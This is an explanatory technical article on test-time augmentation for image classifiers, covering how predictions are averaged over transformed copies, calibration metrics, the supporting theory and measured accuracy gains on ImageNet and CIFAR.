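# Test-time augmentation for image classifiers and its effect on reliability

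## What test-time augmentation is and how its results are measured

Test-time augmentation means running a trained image classifier on several altered versions of a picture, such as a mirror image, a crop, or a slightly rotated or recoloured version, and combining the predictions into one. The classifier does not change, and the basic method needs no new training data. Using ten versions takes about ten times as much computation as using one.

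An image classifier is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns one number for each class it can recognise. These raw scores are its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

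People usually train such networks with data augmentation. Before each training image enters the network, a program crops it at random and may also flip it or shift its colours. The label stays the same, because a mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat. This gives the network more variety than the dataset contains. *Test Time Augmentation (TTA)*, a documentation page for the image transformation library Albumentations, explains that the random alterations normally stop after training, and the classifier makes one prediction from one resized and centrally cropped image. Most comparisons use this central-crop prediction as the baseline. Test-time augmentation alters the image at this stage too, and averages the network's predictions on the different versions. The alterations still change a trained network's predictions a little, so averaging can cancel some of the errors.

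### The procedure

1. Transform: apply M transformations t_1, …, t_M to the test image x, which gives M copies.
2. Predict: run the unchanged classifier on every copy.
3. Combine: merge the M predictions into one, most simply by averaging the probabilities for each class y.

In symbols:

p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ p(y|t_m(x)), with the sum running from m = 1 to M.

The transformations may include one that leaves the image unchanged, in which case the original is one of the copies. The set of transformations and their strengths is the policy. Some policies are fixed, such as the same ten crops for every image, and others draw random crops and flips each time. A copy can also go through several operations in a row, such as a crop, a flip and a change of contrast. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) write that the user must decide which transformations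 to include and how to combine the resulting predictions. The choice of transformations determines the number of copies, which varies widely. Mirroring alone gives two, while *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026), a study of medical images, covers one to a hundred.

Test-time augmentation leaves the network unchanged, including the values it stores besides its weights. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values (its activations) on a steady scale. During training, such a layer subtracts the current batch's mean from each activation, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running estimates of the means and variances. At test time it normally uses these stored estimates, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. The estimates come from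 the training images, so they may not fit the activations produced by an augmented copy that looks very different. For this reason, Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Policy Search*, filled the empty borders of shifted and rotated images with mirrored background instead of black.

Test-time augmentation doesn't change the model's weights or stored statistics. Test-time adaptation, a different family of methods, uses unlabelled test images to change one or the other. Papers abbreviate both names as "TTA", which can be confusing. For example, *StableTTA* (2026) has "test-time adaptation" in its full title but uses "TTA" in its text for passing flipped and cropped copies through one fixed model. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several independently trained networks, all of which have to be trained and stored, whereas test-time augmentation gets its several predictions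 from one network.

### Three ways of combining, on one example

Suppose a classifier has to label a photograph of a cat as cat, fox or dog. The policy uses three versions of the photograph: the original, its mirror image and a crop. The probabilities in the first three rows below are invented.

| | Cat | Fox | Dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | fox |
| Mirror image | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | cat |
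| Crop | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat |
| Average of probabilities | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | cat |
| Average of logits, then softmax | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.08 | cat |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | 0 votes | cat |

The classifier mislabels the original image when it sees only that version. Averaging the probabilities for cat over all three versions gives (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.60)/3 = 0.60, which is higher than the average of 0.32 for fox, so the combined label is correct.

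To average logits instead, we can use the natural logarithms of the probabilities as the logits, because they differ from the real ones only by a constant for each copy. For cat, the three values are −0.92, −0.22 and −0.51, with a mean of −0.55. The means for fox and dog are −1.26 and −2.53, and softmax turns the three means into the fifth row of the table. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of each class's probabilities (the cube root of the product of the three) and rescaling so that the classes sum to one.

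Majority voting counts only the predicted labels, so one vote for fox and two for cat gives cat. Because it ignores confidence, two low-confidence predictions can outvote a very confident one. When a model returns only a label, voting is the option that remains. *Exploiting Test-Time Augmentation in Federated Learning for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) likewise uses the arithmetic mean for probabilities and voting for labels. A less common method, which Shanmugam and colleagues include among their baselines, takes the highest logit for each class across all copies.

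All three methods agree here, but they can disagree. Suppose the classifier were much surer of its mistake on the original, with 0.01 for cat, 0.90 for fox and 0.09 for dog, and its outputs for the other two copies were unchanged. The average probability would be 0.47 for cat and 0.45 for fox, so averaging probabilities would still narrowly favor cat. Voting would also still choose cat. Averaging the logits would give about 0.29 for cat and 0.58 for fox, so that method would wrongly choose fox.

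Albumentations recommends averaging logits, partly on the ground that the geometric mean gives less weight to overconfident wrong predictions. In the altered example, it gives them more weight. A geometric mean sharply lowers the score of any class to which the classifier assigns a probability near zero on even one copy, whether or not that prediction is right. This helps when correct predictions rule out the wrong class and hurts when a mistaken one rules out the correct class, so the arithmetic alone gives no general reason to prefer averaging logits.

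### Where the practice comes from

The usual reference point is AlexNet, the network that won Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. Its inputs were 224-by-224-pixel patches cut from 256-by-256-pixel images. In training, the patches came from random positions, and mirroring doubled the number of possible patches. At test time, the three researchers used ten-crop evaluation. They took five patches from each image, one from each corner and one from the centre, added the mirror image of each, and averaged the softmax outputs over the ten. The patches overlap heavily, and even those from opposite corners share about 73% of their area.

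Later ImageNet papers adopted the practice. Shanmugam and colleagues trace variants of it through the papers that introduced ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, three widely used network designs. These variants added rescaling to the crops and flips, and their details differed from paper to paper. In 2020, Molchanov and colleagues described multi-crop evaluation as a standard protocol for large-scale image classification. Most papers mentioned it only as a supplementary detail, and Shanmugam and colleagues found no systematic study in them of what each transformation contributed.

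The habit also makes published results harder to compare, because some networks are scored with ten crops and others with one. Albumentations warns that some papers report gains over older work that may come entirely from the extra copies of each image. A fair comparison evaluates both networks the same way.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from the CIFAR and ImageNet collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes, and each has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The 2012 version of ImageNet, which researchers normally use, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. Researchers usually use its 50,000 validation images as the test set, though some tune a method on half of them and score it on the other half. Image size matters for test-time augmentation because a crop can move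 much further across an ImageNet photograph than across a CIFAR image.

For damaged images the standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 kinds of image corruption by algorithm:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
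- weather: snow, frost, fog and altered brightness
- digital: altered contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C contains 15 types of corruption at five severities each, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Models are meant to be trained on clean images and to encounter the corruptions only at test time. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same idea to the smaller CIFAR images. Molchanov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C images are already cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, so test-time augmentation can't recover the outer parts of the photograph that a corner crop would normally include.

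### The measures

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct class the highest probability. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as right if the correct class is among the five most probable. Top-1 accuracy ignores confidence, so a correct prediction made with probability 0.51 counts the same as one made with probability 0.99.

The log-likelihood does take account of it. For each of n test images, take the logarithm of the probability given to the true class y_i, then average:

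LL = (1/n) Σ log p(y_i|x_i)

The best value is zero, and lower values are worse. In the first cat example, the original image alone contributes log 0.40 = −0.92 and the averaged prediction contributes log 0.60 = −0.51. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, since a probability of 0.01 for the true class contributes −4.6.

The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Lower is better. For the original cat photograph, the score is 0.60² + 0.50² + 0.10² = 0.62; for the averaged probabilities, it is about 0.27. Some papers, including *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020), also divide the sum by the number of classes, which turns these scores into 0.21 and 0.09. With 1,000 classes, the division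 makes the score 1,000 times smaller, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same convention.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency of being right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, a calibrated classifier gets about 80 right. The common summary is the expected calibration error, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used as their main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share n_b/n of the predictions:

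ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Say 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90 and 48 of them are right (accuracy 0.80), while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 26 are right (accuracy 0.65). Then:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08.

The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and both errors increase its measured miscalibration. This measure is a biased estimate of the true miscalibration, and the bias can differ between models.

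Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct miscalibrated probabilities. It divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The user picks the T that gives the highest log-likelihood on labelled images held out from training. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted labels and the accuracy don't change.

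Averaging probabilities over copies leaves no single list of logits to divide by T. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that using the logarithms of the probabilities instead gives exactly the same result, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 2, the averaged probabilities 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08 from the cat example become about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.18. Scaling is guaranteed to leave the predicted label unchanged only when it is applied after the copies have been combined. In the altered example, averaging probabilities narrowly favours cat, but dividing each copy's logits by 2 before averaging the probabilities favours fox, 0.43 to 0.38.

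The calibrated log-likelihood is the log-likelihood after temperature scaling. Ashukha and colleagues introduced it because comparing methods at badly chosen temperatures can produce almost any ranking, and correcting this takes little computation. They split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves. They average the results over five random splits.

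On ImageNet-C the usual figure is the mean corruption error. For each kind of corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E^AlexNet_{s,c}

The final score is the mean over the 15 kinds of damage, expressed as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the harder kinds from dominating the average. AlexNet therefore scores 100, lower scores are better, and scores above 100 are possible. A score of 75 means that the classifier's errors, averaged over the 15 kinds, are three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it gets 75% of the images wrong. For the CIFAR versions, Molchanov and colleagues skip the division and report the plain average error rate, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

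## Why averaging over transformed copies can reduce error

Averaging helps when a classifier makes somewhat different mistakes on different copies of an image, because the differences partly cancel. Mistakes that occur on every copy remain. How much averaging helps depends on how similar the mistakes are and on whether the copies are harder to classify than the original.

### Correlated errors

Take the probability that a classifier gives to the true class, and call its distance from 1 the error. Suppose that, over many test images, the error on each of M copies has the same variance σ², and the errors on any two copies have the same correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M²:

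Var(average) = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Only the second term shrinks as M grows. If σ² = 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2), ρ = 0.8 and M = 10, the variance of the average is 0.032 + 0.0008 = 0.0328, which is 18% lower than σ². If the errors were independent, it would be 0.004, which is 90% lower.

Further copies add little. With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, two copies reduce the variance by 10%, ten by 18% and a hundred by 19.8%, and the reduction cannot exceed 20%. Whatever the correlation, M copies achieve a fraction 1 − 1/M of the possible reduction, so two copies achieve half of it.

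Errors on the transformed copies should be highly correlated. Every copy passes through the same weights, so a network that never learned to tell two dog breeds apart will confuse them in the mirror image too. The copies also share most of their pixels. If the network saw flips and crops in training, it has also learned to respond similarly to flipped and cropped copies. The members of a deep ensemble have different weights, so their errors can differ more.

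Variance is also only part of the squared error. The rest is the square of the mean error, and averaging can't remove a mean error that all the copies share.

The formula optimistically assumes that every copy is as easy to classify as the original. Suppose the original has an error variance of 0.04 but each of ten copies has 0.06, again with a correlation of 0.8. The average of the ten has a variance of 0.0492, which is higher than that of the original alone.

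Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, gives a version that allows for such differences. Let Γ_ij be the error on copy i times the error on copy j, averaged over the data, and let w_i be the weight of copy i, with the weights summing to 1. The expected squared error of the weighted average is

Error = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j Γ_ij

If the errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and the weights are equal, this comes to 1/M of the copies' average error (Kimura's Theorem 2), which matches the case ρ = 0 above. Real copies don't meet the condition of uncorrelated errors. Kimura notes that they all depend on one network, so their errors will be very highly correlated.

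Highly correlated errors also cause trouble for Kimura's formula for the best weights, which uses the inverse of the matrix Γ. They make Γ nearly singular, so small mistakes in estimating it change the weights a lot. The formula can also give negative weights, which Kimura's definition rules out. Suppose the original image has a squared error of 0.04, a crop has 0.06, and the average product of their errors is 0.045. The formula gives the original a weight of 1.5 and the crop −0.5. If negative weights are not allowed, the best choice is to ignore the crop, which gives an error of 0.04, compared with 0.0475 for the plain average. A crop should get a positive weight only if the average product of the errors is smaller than the original's squared error.

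Some copies may therefore be useless. In a small simulation with random numbers in place of image predictions, Kimura estimated how often dropping one copy would leave the error no higher. This happened about 38% of the time at a correlation of 0.33 and about 49% of the time at 0.99.

### The guarantee from Jensen's inequality

A different argument needs no assumption about correlations. It concerns the log-loss, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better. For two copies with true-class probabilities p₁ and p₂, the claim is

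−log[(p₁ + p₂)/2] ≤ ½(−log p₁ − log p₂)

Rearranging gives (p₁ + p₂)/2 ≥ √(p₁p₂), which is true because (√p₁ − √p₂)² can't be negative. The general rule is Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, one that curves upwards, the value at an average is at most the average of the values. Since −log is convex, for any M copies

−log[(1/M) Σ p_m] ≤ (1/M) Σ (−log p_m)

Log-loss is convex in the predicted probabilities, so the log-loss of the averaged probabilities is never higher than the average log-loss of the copies. It is also convex in the logits, so the same holds for averaging logits.

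The inequality compares the log-loss of the averaged prediction with the average log-loss of the copies, but a user wants to know whether averaging beats the ordinary prediction on the original. In the earlier cat example, the three versions gave cat probabilities of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.60. Their average log-loss is 0.55, and the averaged prediction has a log-loss of 0.51, consistent with the inequality. The original was the version with 0.40, which has a log-loss of 0.92, so averaging helped. If the original had been the version with 0.80, its log-loss would have been 0.22, and averaging would have more than doubled it, even though the inequality would still hold.

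Kimura's Theorem 1 is the same result for squared error, and it is easy to misread. The introduction to the paper describes the bound as the average error of "an original model", but the quantity in the proof is the average over the M individual predictions. The gap between the two sides has a simple form:

error of the average = average error of the copies − average squared distance of the copies from their mean

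(Kimura's Proposition 2 has a plus sign before the last term, but the equation just above it has the correct minus sign.) For the cat, the average squared error is 0.187 and the spread is 0.027, so the averaged prediction has a squared error of 0.16. Disagreement between copies reduces the averaged prediction's error, but only if it doesn't come with a higher average error. An extreme transformation increases both the disagreement and the average error.

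Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, do compare with the original, in the simplest possible case: two classes, labelled −1 and 1, and one extra copy. Their loss is a quarter of the squared difference between prediction and label. If e is the error rate on the original, e_A the error rate on the copy, and d the share of images on which the two predictions disagree, their Proposition 4.1 amounts to

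change in loss = (e_A − e)/2 − d/4

If the error rates are 20% for the original and 24% for the copy, and the predictions disagree on 10% of images, averaging lowers the loss by 0.005. If the copy's error rate is 26%, averaging raises the loss by 0.005. The benefit of disagreement depends on the choice of loss. When the two predictions disagree, their average is 0, which has a quarter of the squared loss of a full mistake. If a user needs a label and breaks these ties at random, half of the tied images will be mislabeled on average. The expected error rate is then the average of e and e_A, so a less accurate copy can improve the loss without improving the labels.

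The Jensen argument does not apply to accuracy, because the error rate is not a convex function of the probabilities. If three copies give the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 in a two-class problem, two of the three predictions are correct, but the average probability of 0.40 gives the wrong class.

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, show that averaging more predictions never raises the expected value of a convex loss, provided the predictions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Predictions on crops drawn at random from one distribution meet this condition. For independent predictions, they also show that once the average includes enough of them, adding more lowers the chance of error if the average is converging on the right label and raises it if the average is converging on the wrong one. In an experiment,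 they repeatedly ran a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions, with random units switched off each time. As they averaged more runs, the log-loss fell steadily, while accuracy showed no clear trend.

The exchangeability argument supports using ten random crops rather than one, but not using them in place of the original image, because its baseline is a single random crop. Exchangeability treats all copies alike, so the argument doesn't account for the original's special position in a policy.

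### When the guarantee reaches the original

In the cat example, consider only the photograph (0.40) and its mirror image (0.80). If the photographer was equally likely to have taken either version, the log-loss on the original would be 0.92 half the time and 0.22 half the time, a mean of 0.57. Averaging the two predictions gives a log-loss of 0.51 in both cases, which is sometimes worse than the ordinary prediction but better on average.

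Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, state the general conditions. Their paper is mainly about training, but its central lemma covers any function of the data, including a finished classifier's output. It has two assumptions:

- The transformations form a group. Doing nothing is one of them, any two in succession make another, and each has an inverse. Mirroring qualifies, since mirroring twice restores the original.
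- The data distribution is invariant. A transformed image with its label is exactly as likely as the untransformed image with the same label.

The second assumption closes the gap in the Jensen argument. If mirrored photographs are statistically identical to unmirrored ones, the classifier's expected log-loss on them is the same too. The average copy is then as good as the original, and

expected loss of the average ≤ expected loss of the average copy = expected loss on the original

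Because the transformations form a group, a policy that includes all of them gives the same averaged prediction for every transformed version of an image. The inequality doesn't require the whole group, and Chen and colleagues show that the variance also falls for a finite selection of its members.

Their lemma also gives the size of the reduction in variance, which equals the variance of the classifier's predictions among the versions of one image, averaged over images. For mirroring, this is a quarter of the mean squared difference between the two predictions. In the earlier example, with σ² = 0.04 and ρ = 0.8, the predictions on an image and its mirror image would typically differ by about 0.13, and averaging them would reduce the variance by 0.004.

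A fully invariant network therefore gains nothing from averaging, because its output is the same for every copy, so ρ is 1 and the variance stays at σ². The less sensitive a network is to a transformation, the less averaging can help. Training with augmented images is the usual way to reduce that sensitivity, but it seldom removes it completely. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that such training minimises an average loss over transformed images and does not, in general, produce an invariant function. They also found in experiments that the learned invariance can fail on data unlike the training set. Averaging over the whole group makes the output invariant on any input, and they prove that, under the same two assumptions, it never raises an expected convex loss.

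Averaging over every transformation in a large group takes a lot of computation. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, prove that a random sample can approximate the full average, and that the number of transformations needed grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. This matters for the language-model prompts on which they tested it, since a graph with 20 nodes has about 2 × 10¹⁸ relabellings. It matters much less for images, because a square image has only eight versions under quarter turns and mirroring. At 95% confidence, their bound is uninformative until the sample exceeds 36, so it is simpler to run all eight. The theorem also covers only how closely the sample matches the full average, so the sample can match it well and still predict poorly if the full average does.

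### Which image transformations meet the conditions

Few transformations in common use satisfy both assumptions.

| Transformations | Form a group? | Leave the data distribution unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Yes | Nearly, for most everyday photographs; not for text |
| Quarter turns of a square image | Yes | Plausibly for microscope or aerial images; not for upright scenes |
| Rotations of up to 15 degrees | No: two turns of 10 degrees make 20, and the corners leave the frame | No: most photographs are level, and the new borders need filling |
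| Random crops, resized | No: nothing restores the missing pixels | No: objects become larger, off-centre or cut off |
| Changes of brightness | No: pixels that reach pure white lose their detail | Roughly, if the changes are small |

Random crops, the most common choice after mirroring, meet neither condition. A crop has no inverse, and a crop of a crop covers less of the picture than the policy allows. People also tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame, so a corner crop is not a typical photograph. Cropping may also change which label is correct. Shanmugam and colleagues found that crops shift predictions towards small or off-centre objects, so that a picture labelled "palace" can be classified as "dome". Crops may still help, but whether they do has to be measured.

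Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) show in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* that a transformation can preserve an image's label and still make a classifier less accurate. A coffee mug keeps its label at any angle, but photographs usually show it upright with the handle at the side, and a classifier can come to rely on that. The problem is sharper for handwritten digits, because a 6 and a 9 look alike once rotated. A network that the researchers trained on upright digits classified 98.8% of upright test digits correctly, but only 40.7% after random quarter turns. Jensen's inequality still applies to such copies, but improving on their average loss means little when the classifier does so badly on them.

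They also prove that, in linear regression with more data points than features, averaging can increase the error without limit even when the transformations don't affect the true answer. In one example, the inputs are three numbers and the transformations reorder them, so the only invariant feature is their sum. Let R² be the share of the sum's variance that the differences between the numbers can predict. Ordinary regression has an expected error of 3c, where c depends on the noise and the sample size. Averaging over all the orderings at test time changes this to c/(1 − R²). If R² is zero, as it is for invariant data, averaging cuts the error by two thirds. At R² = 2/3, averaging makes no difference. At 0.9 the error is 10c, and it grows without limit as R² approaches 1.

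Averaging can fail here because the fitted model spreads its estimate over correlated features, so mistakes in one coefficient offset those in another. Averaging removes the non-invariant features, and the mistakes in the remaining coefficients are then no longer offset. Training on the transformed data avoids this because the model fits its coefficients without the non-invariant features, and Lawrence and colleagues prove that such training always helps in this setting. Because the result is for linear regression, it suggests that averaging might hurt a neural network but doesn't predict that it will. It also shows why the positive theorems need their second assumption, that the data are invariant. For example, *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) relies on this assumption to prove a strictly positive benefit from invariance in linear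 models.

Lawrence and colleagues test this assumption without class labels by transforming half of a dataset at random and training a second classifier to tell the two halves apart. If the distribution is invariant, the classifier can do no better than 50% on new images. If every image has one fixed orientation, the maximum accuracy for a group of G transformations is 1 − 1/(2G), which is 75% for mirroring and 87.5% for quarter turns. Their classifier reached 86.9% on handwritten digits, so the digits are almost as far from invariant as they could be.

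Most photographs probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and Chen and colleagues extend their theory to approximate invariance. For squared error, averaging is certain to help if the variance among copies, V, exceeds a penalty

Δ = D(D + 2|b| + 4B)

Here D measures how far the distribution of predictions shifts between original and transformed images, b is the mean error on the originals, and B is the largest possible prediction, which is 1 for a probability. The condition is strict. In the mirroring example V was 0.004, so D would have to be below 0.001. If D is larger, averaging may still help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem is even less useful for log-loss, because the corresponding penalty grows with the steepest slope of the loss, and the slope of −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

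## How much accuracy it adds on large image benchmarks

Averaging predictions over ten to thirty crops and flips has typically added 0.5 to 2 percentage points of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Most of that evidence comes from convolutional networks from 2014 to 2020. In 2026, *StableTTA* reported gains of less than 0.5 percentage points on two stronger networks.

### Crops and flips on ImageNet

In 2020, Molchanov and colleagues compared several hand-made policies on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, and on two sizes of the later EfficientNet family. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent on 25,000 images, half of the ImageNet validation set. Each random copy combines a random rescaling, a crop and a possible flip.

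| | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B2 | EfficientNet-B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central crop | 79.21 | 80.43 | 83.78 |
| Five crops | 80.00 | 81.50 | 84.26 |
| Ten crops | 80.07 | 81.65 | 84.28 |
| 5 random copies | 79.82 | 81.22 | 84.08 |
| 10 random copies | 80.32 | 81.85 | 84.33 |
| 20 random copies | 80.63 | 82.04 | 84.54 |

Ten-crop evaluation raised accuracy by 0.86, 1.22 and 0.50 percentage points, and twenty random copies raised it by 1.42, 1.61 and 0.76. Five crops gave nearly all of the ten-crop gain. On EfficientNet-B5, adding their mirror images raised accuracy by 0.02 points, or five images out of 25,000.

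Shanmugam and colleagues averaged the logits over a fixed set of 30 copies of each image, which combined two flips, five crops and three scales (the original size, 4% larger and 10% larger). The last column of the table below gives the accuracy that *StableTTA* lists for the standard public version of each network with one ordinary crop.

| | Original | Average of 30 | Gain | Usual single-crop accuracy |
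|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.37 | 71.02 | 1.65 | 69.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.38 | 72.69 | 1.31 | 71.88 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.66 | 72.45 | 2.79 | 77.29 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.78 | 76.91 | 1.13 | 76.13 |

ResNet-50 starts from a lower baseline here because Molchanov and colleagues used a version trained with stronger augmentation. Both versions gained about a point. InceptionV3 gained by far the most, from a baseline more than seven points below its usual accuracy.

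On the small CIFAR images, Molchanov and colleagues averaged predictions over up to a hundred random crops and flips. Three networks that already scored 97% to 98% on CIFAR-10 gained about 0.4 percentage points each. On CIFAR-100, two gained about 1.5 points and the third, a VGG network, gained 3.2.

### Number of copies

A random crop is usually a worse view of the subject than the central crop, so it takes several random copies to match the central crop's accuracy. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) reports needing about four in most of its experiments. The first table is consistent with this: five random copies did worse than five fixed crops on every network, while ten did better than ten fixed crops. Doubling from ten to twenty random copies added only another 0.2 to 0.3 points.

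Each extra copy starts to add less accuracy sooner on CIFAR-100, where crop positions can vary only slightly. Five randomly augmented copies gave about three quarters of the gain from a hundred.

Some early ImageNet papers used far more than ten crops. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, used 144. Each image was resized to four sizes, and three squares were taken from each size. Each square gave six views, and a mirrored copy of each view was added. Top-5 error fell from 10.07% with one crop to 9.15% with ten and 7.89% with 144. Going from 10 to 144 crops reduced the error more than going from 1 to 10, although the paper calls the benefit of extra crops marginal beyond a reasonable number. The increase to 144 also introduced new image sizes, so the further improvement can't be attributed to the number of crops alone.

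*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) reports a top-1 error for the later Inception-v3 of 21.2% with one crop, 19.47% with 12 and 18.77% with 144. Going from 12 crops to 144 reduced the error by 0.7 percentage points.

### Network size

Stronger networks tend to gain less. Shanmugam and colleagues note this for plain averaging, and their results for two ResNets fit the pattern. *Enhanced Performance of Pre-Trained Networks by Matched Augmentation Distributions* (2022) shows it most clearly, by averaging over ten random crops on EfficientNets of increasing size. The smallest, B0, gained 1.18 points, B2 gained 0.51, B3 gained 0.36 and B4 gained 0.19. A better network has fewer errors to fix, but that explains only part of the decline, because the share of errors that averaging removed also fell, from about 5% for B0 to 1% for B4.

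This series does not compare the networks on equal terms, because the baseline for B0 was a central crop that cut off the edges of the picture, while the baseline for the larger networks used the whole image. Random crops could therefore show B0 parts of the picture that its baseline left out. In experiments by Molchanov and colleagues, EfficientNet-B2 gained 1.42 points from ten random copies, nearly three times its gain in this series, so the gain clearly depends a lot on the details of the set-up.

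Other families show little or no trend. *StableTTA* collects published ten-crop results for four DenseNets, convolutional networks with 121 to 264 layers. From shallowest to deepest, they gained 1.41, 1.72, 1.12 and 1.35 points. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) compared one crop with twelve on four Inception networks. Its single-crop figures come from a slightly easier subset of the images, which raises accuracy by about 0.3 points. After correcting for that, the gains were between 1.5 and 1.8 points, and only slightly smaller for the stronger networks.

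### Training images per class

Shanmugam and colleagues also found that the gain rises with the number of training images per class, with a correlation of 0.95 and a p-value of 0.04. This is very weak evidence because it comes from only four datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102 (photographs of 102 kinds of flower) and STL-10 (small photographs in ten classes). With four data points, the two-sided p-value of a correlation is one minus its absolute value, so even a correlation of 0.9 would miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

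CIFAR-100 and STL-10 both have 500 labelled training images per class, yet plain averaging added 1.33 points on one and 0.66 on the other. The researchers' explanation is that many examples per class let a network learn invariances, which averaging then exploits. This fits Flowers-102 poorly, because they took networks already trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer. Those networks had therefore learned how to respond to crops from ImageNet's far larger classes.

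The flower classifiers also had less room to improve. Their average gain was 0.41 points, against 1.72 on ImageNet. The gains are closer as a share of the networks' errors, at roughly 4% and 6%.

### Object size and resolution

Replacing the central crop with a set of augmented copies can average out mistakes. Some augmentation policies also change the apparent size of objects, which can raise accuracy on its own.

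Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out why. In standard training, a program picks a random region covering anywhere from 8% to 100% of the picture and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. At test time, it resizes the whole picture so that the shorter side is 256 pixels, and cuts out the middle 224. Take a square picture, and let σ be the side of the training region as a fraction of the picture's side. Then

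object size at test / object size in training = σ · 256/224

The average σ is about 0.7, so objects look about 0.8 times as large at test time as in training. Convolutional networks have no built-in ability to recognise objects at new sizes and must learn it from examples.

The remedy they tried first was to give the same ResNet-50 a single, larger central crop:

| Test crop (pixels) | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
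|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy (%) | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

The network gained 1.4 points at 288 pixels without averaging, using about 1.65 times the computation. Molchanov and colleagues got the same gain from twenty random copies of each image on their own ResNet-50.

Ten-crop evaluation avoids this confound because the corner crops show objects at the same magnification as the central one, so its gain of 0.86 points on ResNet-50 must come from something else. Random rescaled copies do enlarge objects, as do GoogLeNet's 144 crops, which include views magnified by up to 38%. Enlarging objects by 25% would correct the average mismatch in object size. Neither set of results includes a single larger crop as a baseline, so neither separates the benefit of averaging from that of a better object size.

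A little of the gain remains once the mismatch is gone. Touvron and colleagues then retrained the last layers of ResNet-50 for larger test images, which brought it to 79.0% accuracy with one crop. Averaging its predictions at two resolutions raised this to 79.5%. PNASNet-5-Large, a bigger network retrained the same way, went from 83.7% with one crop to 83.9% with ten. Both gains are smaller than most of the older ones, though two networks are limited evidence.

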